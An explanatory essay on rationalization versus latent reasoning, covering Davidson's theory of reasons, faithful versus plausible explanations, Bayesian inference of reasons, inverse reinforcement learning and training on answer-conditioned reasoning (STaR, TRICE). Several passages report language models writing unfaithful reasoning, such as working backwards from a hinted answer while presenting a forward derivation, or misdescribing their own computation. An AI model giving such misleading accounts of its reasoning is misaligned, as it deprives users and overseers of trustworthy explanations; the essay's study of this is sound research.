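# Post-hoc rationalization versus latent reasoning: why an explanation that fits an action need not say why it was taken

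## Two ways to explain an action

People can explain an action by reasoning forward from the situation alone until they reach an action, or by starting with the known action and looking for reasons that would lead to it. An explanation can fit an action without being the reason it happened. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes a stated reason the real one, and psychologists have run experiments on how well people explain their own choices. AI researchers now face this problem with language models, which generate text and often write out reasoning before they answer.

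*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a café who orders a glass of orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" are both consistent with the order, but only the second explains the choice of drink, since thirst would more naturally have led to water. The difference matters to the paper's goal of having language models predict how a particular person will respond, because an explanation that fits many other orders equally well is little help in predicting the next one.

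The better explanation may still be false. The customer may have a cold and believe in vitamin C, or may have copied a friend who ordered juice first. Either reason would explain choosing juice over water as well as a fondness for juice does, and we can't tell from the order alone which of the three was the actual reason.

The *context*, c, is all the information available to the person or model when it acted. The *action*, a, is the observed output to be explained, such as a choice, an answer or a spoken reply. A *reasoning trace*, r, is a text that sets out steps or reasons leading from a context to an action. In the café, c includes the menu and the heat of the afternoon, a is the order, and "I like orange juice" is a very short r.

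*Latent reasoning* is the process that in fact led from c to a, whether or not anyone ever put it into words. Zhu and colleagues treat the person as an unknown function M, which takes the context and the reasoning that the context sets off, and returns the action. In slightly simplified notation:

M(c, r(c)) → a

Here r(c) stands for the latent reasoning process itself, which leads to the action a. It depends on the context c and not on a, because a person who is still reasoning has no action to consult yet. A *rationalization* is a trace that somebody fits to both the context and an action that is already known or settled: r = f(c, a).

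*Context-elicited reasoning* is a trace that someone produces from the context c alone, before seeing any action. It is appealing because it goes from context to action, as latent reasoning does, but it is not the same thing. A stranger who knew only the menu and the weather could sincerely reason their way to an iced coffee when the customer chose orange juice. Even if the stranger also arrived at orange juice, their reasoning need not match the customer's.

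Zhu and colleagues worry that many different traces are consistent with the same c and a, so a rationalization can justify the action without reflecting the process behind it. They think the problem is milder in mathematics, where a derivation built towards a known answer can still be sound, whereas conversation has no such safeguard. Their own method scores rationalizations by whether a model can recover the hidden action from them, but they add that a good score does not establish what the person was thinking.

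In everyday speech, calling an explanation a "rationalization" is an accusation. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones introduced the term to his field in 1908 for the reasons people invent when they do not recognize their own motives. The definition in terms of c and a is neutral because it concerns how someone made the explanation, and an explanation made that way can be true.

### Having a reason and acting on it

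A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. This point is much older than language models. Its classic statement is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

Davidson broke a reason for acting into two parts: a favourable attitude (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, I flip the switch because I want the room lit and believe that flipping the switch will light it. But people have many such pairs at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, makes the trip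 reasonable. If he went only for the haircut, the cream soda was a reason he had that played no part in his going.

Davidson argued that the haircut is the reason for the trip because it caused the trip, and that no weaker connection is enough. His example was a driver who raises an arm when approaching a turn. The driver knows that drivers ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. These facts give the driver a reason to raise an arm, but no amount of such background settles whether that was why the arm went up, since the driver might have been waving to a friend. Placing an action in a sensible pattern shows that there was something to be said for it, but not that the person did it for that reason.

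Not every philosopher accepts that the "because" is causal. Some hold that to explain an action is to cite its goal, and that the real reason can be identified by asking what the person would have done if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have skipped it had it been unhealthy, but eaten it even had it been bland, then health was her reason. Causation is also not quite enough to make a belief and desire someone's reason for acting. Davidson himself later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason, or even on purpose.

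The sides in these disputes agree that a reason must do more than fit an action to explain it, but they disagree about what else is required. The asparagus version is also practical, because an experimenter can sometimes set up the changed case and observe what happens.

Davidson used "rationalization" to mean an explanation that gives the agent's actual reason, which is close to the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues mean by it.

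### Faithful and plausible explanations

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry, Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest. He does not care much about the rainforest, but he is in love with Guinevere, who does, and he hopes to impress her. If an onlooker said that he campaigns because he cares about the rainforest, the explanation would be convincing but wrong.

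AI researchers call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the action. The standard source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. Both terms are older, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace this use of "faithful" back to 1985. They objected that researchers kept conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Suppose engineers attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator will get good at producing explanations that people find convincing, but these may have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give a judge who is considering a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

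Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human readers cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights do not show which words the model relied on.

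Applying "faithful" to a language model requires some idea of how one works. The model receives text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a series of layers transforms. The intermediate lists are the model's *activations*, or hidden states. Researchers can record them, but the numbers are not labeled with what they represent. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the sequence as input, then reasoning, then answer. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, the chain of thought can influence the answer, but it does not necessarily do so.

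Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The chain of thought finds the third side by Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13) and adds up the three sides to get the answer, 30 cm. On their account, a faithful chain must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. It need not report every internal operation, but the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, so that changing a step could change the conclusion.

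They add that the reasoning should be sound. This fits poorly with the rest of what they say, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then have to show the bad reasoning.

This is a very high bar if taken strictly. Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", arguing that any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The café example shows why degrees are useful. The customer may have ordered a drink because they were thirsty, and chosen orange juice because they like it. "I was thirsty" would then be true but would leave out the reason for choosing orange juice.

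### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A chain of thought is not necessarily context-elicited reasoning just because it comes before the answer, and an explanation that a person or model gives afterwards is not necessarily rationalization.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the possibility that a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning, then produces plausible reasoning that has no causal role in the decision. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example using the triangle. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy it into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. They also recount a real case, in which the prompt set a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that went from an intermediate value of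 0.8 to a final answer of 4. When researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

In other cases, the model reaches its answer during the chain of thought. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut off the reasoning after successive steps and asked the model for its answer. On problems it eventually got right, the model had the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, and the answer emerged gradually over later steps. Barez and colleagues, though sceptical, discuss the view that on hard tasks the written steps are necessary to the computation because the model relies on them to make progress. Where that is true, part of the latent reasoning takes place through the text. They conclude that faithfulness needs checking task by task, which seems right given how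 much these cases differ.

Most explanations people give in daily life come after the action, and it would be strange to dismiss them all. If the driver is asked later why the arm went up, "I was signalling" will usually be correct. In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) quotes Davidson's remark that we can be wrong about our own reasons on rare occasions, but usually know them without evidence or observation. Speaks objects that Davidson never makes it intelligible how anyone could know a cause in that way. Experiments are also needed to find out how rare the mistakes are.

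An explanation given after an action can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, using internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. Researchers had to examine the internal computation to show that the explanation was inaccurate, because the fact that it came after the answer would not have shown this.

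### The other meaning of "latent reasoning"

Computer scientists also use "latent reasoning" for a way of building models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (a different Zhu from the one in the café), review systems that carry out multi-step reasoning in their hidden states instead of writing it down. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) explains the usual mechanism. An ordinary model turns its hidden state into a token at every step and takes that token as its next input. A latent-reasoning model instead feeds the hidden state straight back in, does this several times, and returns to text only for the answer.

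The motive for latent reasoning is efficiency. By the survey's estimate, a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers carries some 40,960. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the typical length of such reasoning as only around ten steps. However, this reasoning leaves no trace to read.

In that sense, latent reasoning is a design that some models have and others lack. In the café sense, every agent that reasons its way to an action has it, including the customer and a model that writes pages of chain of thought. Wang (2026) uses the term in something closer to the café sense in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, and argues that even in ordinary language models, most reasoning takes place along a path of hidden states, which the written text reports only in part. Wang offers this as a default working hypothesis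 and allows that the text itself may carry the reasoning on tasks that force a model to work through explicit steps.

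## The theory of why many explanations fit one action

Thirst, a taste for orange juice and a belief in vitamin C can all lead a café customer to order juice, but not equally often. Probability theory gives a rule, based on these differences, for how much a single order should change an observer's opinion about the reason for it. The same rule helps show what goes wrong when someone reasons backwards from an action to its reason.

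### Bayes' rule applied to reasons

Treat each candidate trace r as a hypothesis about the customer's latent reasoning. Write p(r | c) for the probability that a person in context c reasons along the lines of r, and p(a | c, r) for the probability that a person who reasons that way in that context goes on to do a. The probability that both happen is the product of the two:

p(r, a | c) = p(r | c) · p(a | c, r)

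It also equals the probability of the action times the probability of the reasoning given the action:

p(r, a | c) = p(a | c) · p(r | c, a)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by p(a | c) gives Bayes' rule. Since p(a | c) is the same for every candidate r, it only scales the answers so that they add up to 1, and the rule is easier to read without it (∝ means "is proportional to"):

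p(r | c, a) ∝ p(r | c) · p(a | c, r)

The *posterior*, on the left, is the probability of each line of reasoning for an observer who has seen the action. The first factor on the right, the *prior*, is how common that reasoning is in such a context, regardless of what people end up doing. The second, the *likelihood*, is how reliably the reasoning leads to this action. When people say that an explanation fits an action, they usually mean that its likelihood is high. But an explanation with a high likelihood can have a tiny prior. For example, a spy whose signal is orange juice would almost certainly order it, but hardly anyone in a café is a spy.

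Suppose that 60% of the customers on a hot afternoon come in because they are thirsty, 20% because they like orange juice and 20% because they want vitamins. To keep the sums simple, each customer has only one reason. Thirsty customers order juice 10% of the time, juice lovers 70% and vitamin seekers 40%. One customer orders juice, then later orders it again at a counter that also sells vitamin tablets.

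| Reason | Prior | Chance of juice, first counter | After one order | Chance of juice, second counter | After two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Liking juice | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Wanting vitamins | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

For the first order, prior times likelihood is 0.06 for thirst, 0.14 for liking juice and 0.08 for vitamins. These add up to 0.28, and dividing each by 0.28 gives the fourth column. Thirst has gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely. Liking juice is now the most likely, but with a probability of only 0.5.

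The second order is much stronger evidence, because most vitamin seekers at that counter would have bought the tablets. A second juice at the first counter would have raised the probability of "liking juice" only to about 0.72. Repeating an observation helps, but observing a situation where the candidate reasons lead to different actions helps more.

The sums are valid only if the same reason was at work on both days and the list of reasons is complete. The list is incomplete, since a customer may have copied a friend who ordered first. Leaving that reason out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no number of orders can raise.

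Now add habit to the list. Some customers order juice because they always have, and at every counter anyone has watched, they order it exactly as often as the juice lovers do. Split the 0.2 that belonged to liking juice into 0.15 for liking and 0.05 for habit. Each new order multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods, and that ratio is always 1:

odds of liking over habit = (0.15 / 0.05) × 1 × 1 × … = 3

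After two orders, the probability of liking is 0.66 and that of habit is 0.22. After a thousand orders like these, the probabilities of thirst and vitamins are close to zero, and those of liking and habit are 0.75 and 0.25. The observer is now nearly certain that the reason is either liking or habit, but has learned nothing about which, because the 3 to 1 ratio between them comes entirely from the prior.

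*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about general relativity and a rival theory with identical predictions. The relative probability of the two can never change, and this doesn't matter for prediction. Similarly, a café that only wants to know how many oranges to buy doesn't need to know why a customer ordered juice, but the reason matters to anyone trying to explain the order. Unlike the two theories, liking and habit predict the same behavior only in the cases observed so far. If the café started serving sour juice, customers who ordered it because they liked it would soon stop, while those who ordered it out of habit might continue for a week or two.

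### Sampling from the agent's own process

A rationalization depends on both the context and the action, and so does the posterior p(r | c, a). Taking the action into account therefore can't be a mistake in itself.

We can see this without a formula by imagining the customer's own decision process run a thousand times from the same starting point, with the reasoning recorded and then the order. About 600 runs begin with thirst, and 60 of those end in orange juice. Another 200 begin with a liking for juice, and 140 of those end in orange juice. The remaining 200 begin with vitamins, and 80 of those end in orange juice. Of the 280 runs that end in orange juice, 21% begin with thirst, 50% with liking and 29% with vitamins, which is the posterior after one order.

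This procedure is *rejection sampling*. A run produces r and a together with probability p(r | c) · p(a | c, r). The runs that end in the observed action make up a share p(a | c) of all runs, and dividing the joint probability by that share gives Bayes' rule again. Every trace that is kept is context-elicited reasoning, because the action was not available when the trace was produced. A writer who saw the action first and then drew a trace from p(r | c, a) would produce the same traces in the same proportions, apart from chance variation in a finite number of runs.

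The procedure takes 1 / p(a | c) attempts on average to keep one run, so rarer actions need more attempts. The orange juice needs three to four. Zhu and colleagues consider the procedure workable when the action is a choice between two options, but infeasible when it is a free-form conversational reply, because almost no run will reproduce the reply. Several training methods are designed to reach the same distribution with less computation.

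All this assumes access to the agent's own process, and the person or model that writes a rationalization usually has a different one. A health columnist watching the order might believe that 60% of customers want vitamins, 30% are thirsty and 10% like juice. Using the same rates at which each reason leads to juice, the columnist correctly calculates a probability of 0.71 for vitamins and 0.21 for liking juice. This explanation fits the order and follows from the columnist's beliefs, but it mostly reflects what the columnist thinks about other people.

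A writer can also misjudge the likelihoods, or ignore the probabilities and choose the reason that reads best. The problem can remain even when writers explain their own actions, because the process that writes the explanation may not be the one that produced the action, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition.

Suppose, though, that a writer knew the exact probability of each reason. After one order, always naming the most probable reason would be right half the time, and drawing a reason at random in proportion to its probability would be right only about 38% of the time (the sum of the squares of 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29). Better writing can't improve on this, because the context and the action don't contain the missing information.

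### Why this and not that

The complaint that thirst would more likely have led the customer to choose water compares what the customer did with what they might have done instead. Philosophers call an explanation of why someone did one thing rather than another *contrastive*.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why the famine came in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. That may be because the Indian government had failed to store enough food. Both questions are about the same famine, but they differ in their *foil*, the alternative after "rather than", and a good explanation for one foil can be useless for another.

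The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. He gave the example of his visit to Monash University, which had invited him. The invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not, since he had good friends at Oxford too. Lipton objected that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton instead required the explanation to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not happen. He took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares two cases that are alike in every relevant way but one.

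Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, replied that separate histories are not always needed. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, and there is only one coin with one history. A choice between drinks resembles the coin more than it resembles the famine, because one set of tastes bears on every item on the menu. Sober's alternative is a condition on probabilities. For a reason to explain why someone did a rather than some other action b, the reason must make a more probable than b. Written as a ratio of likelihoods:

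p(a | c, r) / p(b | c, r) > 1

Suppose a thirsty customer orders water with probability 0.6 and juice with probability 0.1. The ratio of juice to water is one sixth, so thirst fails to explain why the customer bought juice rather than water. If the same customer would buy a croissant with probability 0.02, the ratio of juice to croissant is 5, so thirst explains fairly well why the customer bought juice rather than a croissant, but that was not the question in the café example.

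A reason can raise the probability of what happened without explaining it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Using the fair coin raised the chance of heads, but Sober points out that its fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails.

Sober's condition also requires the cited cause to be real, which the ratio alone cannot guarantee. If a juice lover orders juice with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.1, the ratio for liking juice is 7. If a vitamin seeker orders juice with probability 0.4 and water with probability 0.05, the ratio for wanting vitamins is 8. By this ratio, wanting vitamins would be the better answer to "why juice rather than water?", even though liking juice is the more probable reason after one order, by 0.50 to 0.29.

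The discrepancy arises because the contrastive ratio compares two actions given the same reason. To decide between reasons, an observer has to compare how probable each reason made the same action, here 0.7 for liking and 0.4 for vitamins, and then take the priors into account. Sober notes that "favouring" an outcome and "favouring" a hypothesis are different senses of the word.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

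So far the observer has seen one or two orders. Computer scientists have studied what an observer could learn from a record of what an agent would do in every situation, and even that record would fit many possible goals.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program chooses actions that move it between states, and it receives a numerical reward in each state. A *reward function* specifies the reward for each state, and a *policy* specifies which action the program takes there. Training normally starts with the reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the policy and searches for the reward function, which corresponds to the desire in Davidson's belief-desire pairs.

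Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function R belongs to the set if, for every alternative action b,

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is a column of rewards, one for each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy π, and P_b is the same table for an agent that takes action b everywhere. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The condition is therefore that following π is never worse than taking b once and then returning to π.

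If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. The agent gains nothing by choosing one action over another, so whatever it does is optimal. Many other reward functions also satisfy the condition. If R is a solution, so is ten times R, and the sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

Ng and Russell suggested rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit an agent's actions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. One is to prefer rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by the widest margin. Another is to prefer small rewards, with most states worth nothing. The margin rule resembles contrastive explanation, since it favours the goal that best accounts for why the agent took one action rather than another. These rules yield a usable answer, but an agent's preferences need not be clear-cut or simple. *Offline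 Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes a more recent approach that estimates the whole set of rewards that fit and postpones choosing one.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent was good at getting what it wanted. People often aren't, so an observer has to work out both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second a *planner*. It takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner, because one can choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

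In Bayes' rule, this is a problem with the likelihood. The 70% chance that a juice lover orders juice was given in the café table without being derived. It depends on an assumption about how people act on their tastes, and without an assumption of this kind there is no likelihood to put in the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more troubling example reverses a sensible planner so that it picks the worst option. A customer who loathes orange juice and always picks the drink they like least orders the same drinks, at every counter, as a juice lover who always picks their favourite. In general, reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel. More observations don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

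Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, gives little reason to reject the upside-down customer, even though that theory seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. By that measure the upside-down customer is barely more complicated than the ordinary one, since a program needs only a short extra instruction to reverse two signs.

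Some degenerate theories are about as simple as any theory that fits can be. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes the person perfectly rational under that theory. A program can build either from the policy in a few steps. A sensible account of a human being has to specify more, such as how much of a buyer's offer for a box of chocolates reflects the chocolates and how much reflects an irrelevant number the buyer had just seen. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would tend to select one of the degenerate theories over the sensible one.

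The signs cancel by definition, so that part of the argument is hard to dispute. The claim that sensible accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that the result fails in a sufficiently contrived language.

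The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain a system's history by laws and starting conditions, and someone could build the starting conditions into the laws without making the program much longer. Nobody concludes from this that physics can't discover laws. But physicists can often restart a system from different conditions and see what stays the same, and an observer who only watches a person can't do that with the person's goals.

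### Assumptions, new situations and interventions

The most common way out is to assume something about rationality. Many methods suppose that people are *noisily rational*: they choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value to them. For two drinks, this means

p(juice) / p(water) = exp(β · (value of juice − value of water))

where β measures how closely choices follow values. A customer who orders juice seven times as often as water has a product of β and the difference in value equal to the natural logarithm of 7, or about 1.95. The behaviour fixes only the product. A difference of 1.95 with β = 1 fits, and so does a difference of 0.39 with β = 5, which describes someone with a milder preference who follows it more strictly. The upside-down customer appears here too, with β = −1 and a difference of −1.95. Assuming that β is positive excludes that customer,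 and this is a reasonable thing to assume about people, but the orders themselves did not establish it.

Assuming that people are noisily rational can mislead, because human errors are often systematic. Under this assumption, someone who means to save money but overspends every month will look like someone who does not care about saving, and more months of data will only strengthen the mistake. *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* works out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of the standard assumptions before the inferred rewards become wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the use of assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and want to find the smallest sufficient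 set.

If an agent is rational, observing it in varied situations can remove almost all doubt about what it values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes a shortest route through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest route goes that way. Its behavior in the first maze fits both possibilities, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how much it values y.

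Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment can recover an agent's rewards to any desired precision, and that the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

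No experiment can show whether an agent counts its rewards in dollars or cents, or whether it gets a fixed bonus everywhere. Amin and Singh sensibly treat these as differences of notation. Experiments cannot rule out the zero reward either, since an agent that cares about nothing might happen to behave as if it cared. In practice, a restricted experimenter also falls short of the theorem's guarantee. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best attempt based on a single maze misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

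A well-chosen extra question can distinguish between explanations of human judgement in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. About 85% rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first statement cannot be more probable than the second.

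Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, consider two accounts that fit this ranking. People may hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", or they may hear "and" as "or". The proposed test starts with a bet that pays if Linda is a bank teller and a feminist, then offers to extend it so that it also pays if she is a bank teller. People who hear "and" as "or" think the bet already covers that, so the extension is worth nothing to them. People who hear "bank teller" as excluding feminists gain a new way to win and should prefer the extended bet.

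Asking for new choices still doesn't show whether a reason caused them, because Bayes' rule holds for any two things that occur together, whichever came first. Suppose that customers think "I like orange juice" only after hearing themselves order it. That thought would accompany most orders of juice, so its posterior probability given an order would be high, even though it caused none of them. Finding out whether a reason affected a choice requires changing the reason and nothing else, as in the example of Mary's asparagus.

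Lipton says the experiment people would really like to perform is to compare a case with itself, changing only the thing in question. Real experiments usually have to use a second, similar case instead. Researchers can come much closer to the ideal with a language model, because they can run the same model again on the same text with one sentence changed.

Interventions and measurements inside the agent can separate explanations that behaviour alone cannot. Serving sour juice would show whether a customer orders it from liking or habit, and examining the customer's brain might show this without the test. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes "black-box" knowledge of an agent, which covers everything it would do in any circumstances, from "white-box" knowledge of its internals. Even white-box knowledge may not be enough to identify preferences. In a comment exchange with Armstrong, Steven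 Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would settle what a person prefers, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. If a bad glass of juice puts the upside-down customer off, an ordinary theory describes this as liking juice less, and the upside-down theory describes it as loathing juice less. Both predict that the orders will stop, so the experimenter still needs independent grounds for calling a particular brain state "liking". Artificial networks raise a similar difficulty, since more than one internal circuit can account for the same output.

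## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers often train language models on examples of reasoning to make them reason better. Questions with checked answers are plentiful, but few come with the steps that lead to the answer. Paying people to write those steps is expensive, and the results can be poor.

Many developers therefore have a language model write the steps, and some show it the answer first. The traces it writes after seeing the answer are rationalizations in the neutral sense, with the question as c and the known answer as a. Developers then use these traces to train a model that will have to answer new questions without seeing the answers first. This difference matters only if reasoning backwards from an answer produces a different kind of text than reasoning forwards from a question.

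### STaR: try first, then use a hint

An influential early version of this practice comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Their method repeats a loop:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and a new question, then writes a trace and an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the researchers keep the trace.
3. If the answer is wrong, they present the question again with the correct answer marked, and the model writes a trace that leads to it. They keep this trace if it ends in the correct answer.
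4. They remove the mark from the question, as if the model had needed no hint, and *fine-tune* the original model (train it further) on everything they kept.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

Steps 1 and 2 are the rejection sampling described earlier, with one attempt per question. On their own, they stop helping once the model fails every question it has not already solved, because failures yield no training examples. The hint in step 3 lets the model produce training examples from questions it failed.

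The benefit of the hint step varied by task. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it scored 72.5% with the hint step and 68.8% without it, against 60.0% after training on answers alone. Hints also let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master shorter ones first. On grade-school maths problems, the hint step raised the score slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions.

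A filter that checks only the final answer lets weak reasoning through, and some of the hinted traces were very weak. Asked where an American town's courthouse is likely to be, the model wrote that the capital city is the location of a state's capital, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. Zelikman and colleagues thought such traces resembled "template-matching more than reasoning". In one variant, they left some hints in the training examples, and the model learned that the marked option was always right. Asked where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that the answer was "train station".

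They were also careful about the traces that needed no hint, because the method could not show whether the model had reached its answer before writing the reasoning.

### Sampling reasoning in the right proportions

A model shown the correct option in its prompt can write traces that it would almost never have written otherwise, so prompting with the answer is not the same as sampling from the posterior p(r | c, a). Two groups in 2023 looked for practical ways to sample from that posterior.

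Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treated the trace as a hidden variable. They trained the model to raise the probability of the correct answer, summed over every trace that might lead to it:

log p(a | c) = log Σ p(r | c) · p(a | c, r), summed over all r

The best small adjustment to the model, found by calculus, is an average over traces drawn from the posterior p(r | c, a). The TRICE algorithm therefore stores one trace per question, which may initially come from a hinted prompt. In each round, the model writes a new trace from the question alone. If the new trace reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one, so a hinted trace lasts only until the model first solves the question unaided. As long as the model changes slowly, the stored traces come to follow the posterior.

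TRICE also gives hard questions more weight than STaR does. STaR in effect weights each question by the model's current chance of getting it right, so a question the model solves 5% of the time gets a twentieth of the weight TRICE would give it. With STaR, the model may therefore fail to improve on the questions from which it has most to learn.

On the same kind of grade-school maths, with a larger model from Google, TRICE scored 74.7%, STaR 53.5%, and training on solutions written by people 58.6%. Simple rejection sampling with four attempts per question scored higher than TRICE, at 77.9%, but TRICE beat it by 72.8% to 64.6% on a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks.

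Phan and colleagues also tried to train a second model to write traces with the answer in view, hoping it would learn to sample from the posterior. Instead, it learned to write what the first model would have written without the answer, then add the correct answer at the end, whether or not the reasoning supported it. In one run, the two models' probabilities diverged by 0.61 nats over the reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so the second model had hardly used the answer while reasoning.

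Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained such a sampler with a different method. They rewarded the model for writing each trace with a probability proportional to p(r, a | c), which is the prior times the likelihood. The inference is *amortized* because training takes a lot of computation but each sample afterwards takes little. The method aims to keep the whole range of traces, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the few that score highest.

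The range of reasoning mattered in a test on sums, where GPT-J could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. After training only on sums of three or four numbers, the model trained by Hu and colleagues solved 40.7% of sums of five numbers. A model trained on worked examples solved 12.8%, and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 5.6%. The traces from reinforcement learning received high rewards but were not valid instructions to the calculator.

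"Right proportions" means right for the language model that supplies the probabilities. If a person gave the answer, even a perfect sample would have the same flaw as the health columnist's explanation of the juice order. TRICE also counts any trace that ends in the correct answer as a success, and Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning before the answer.

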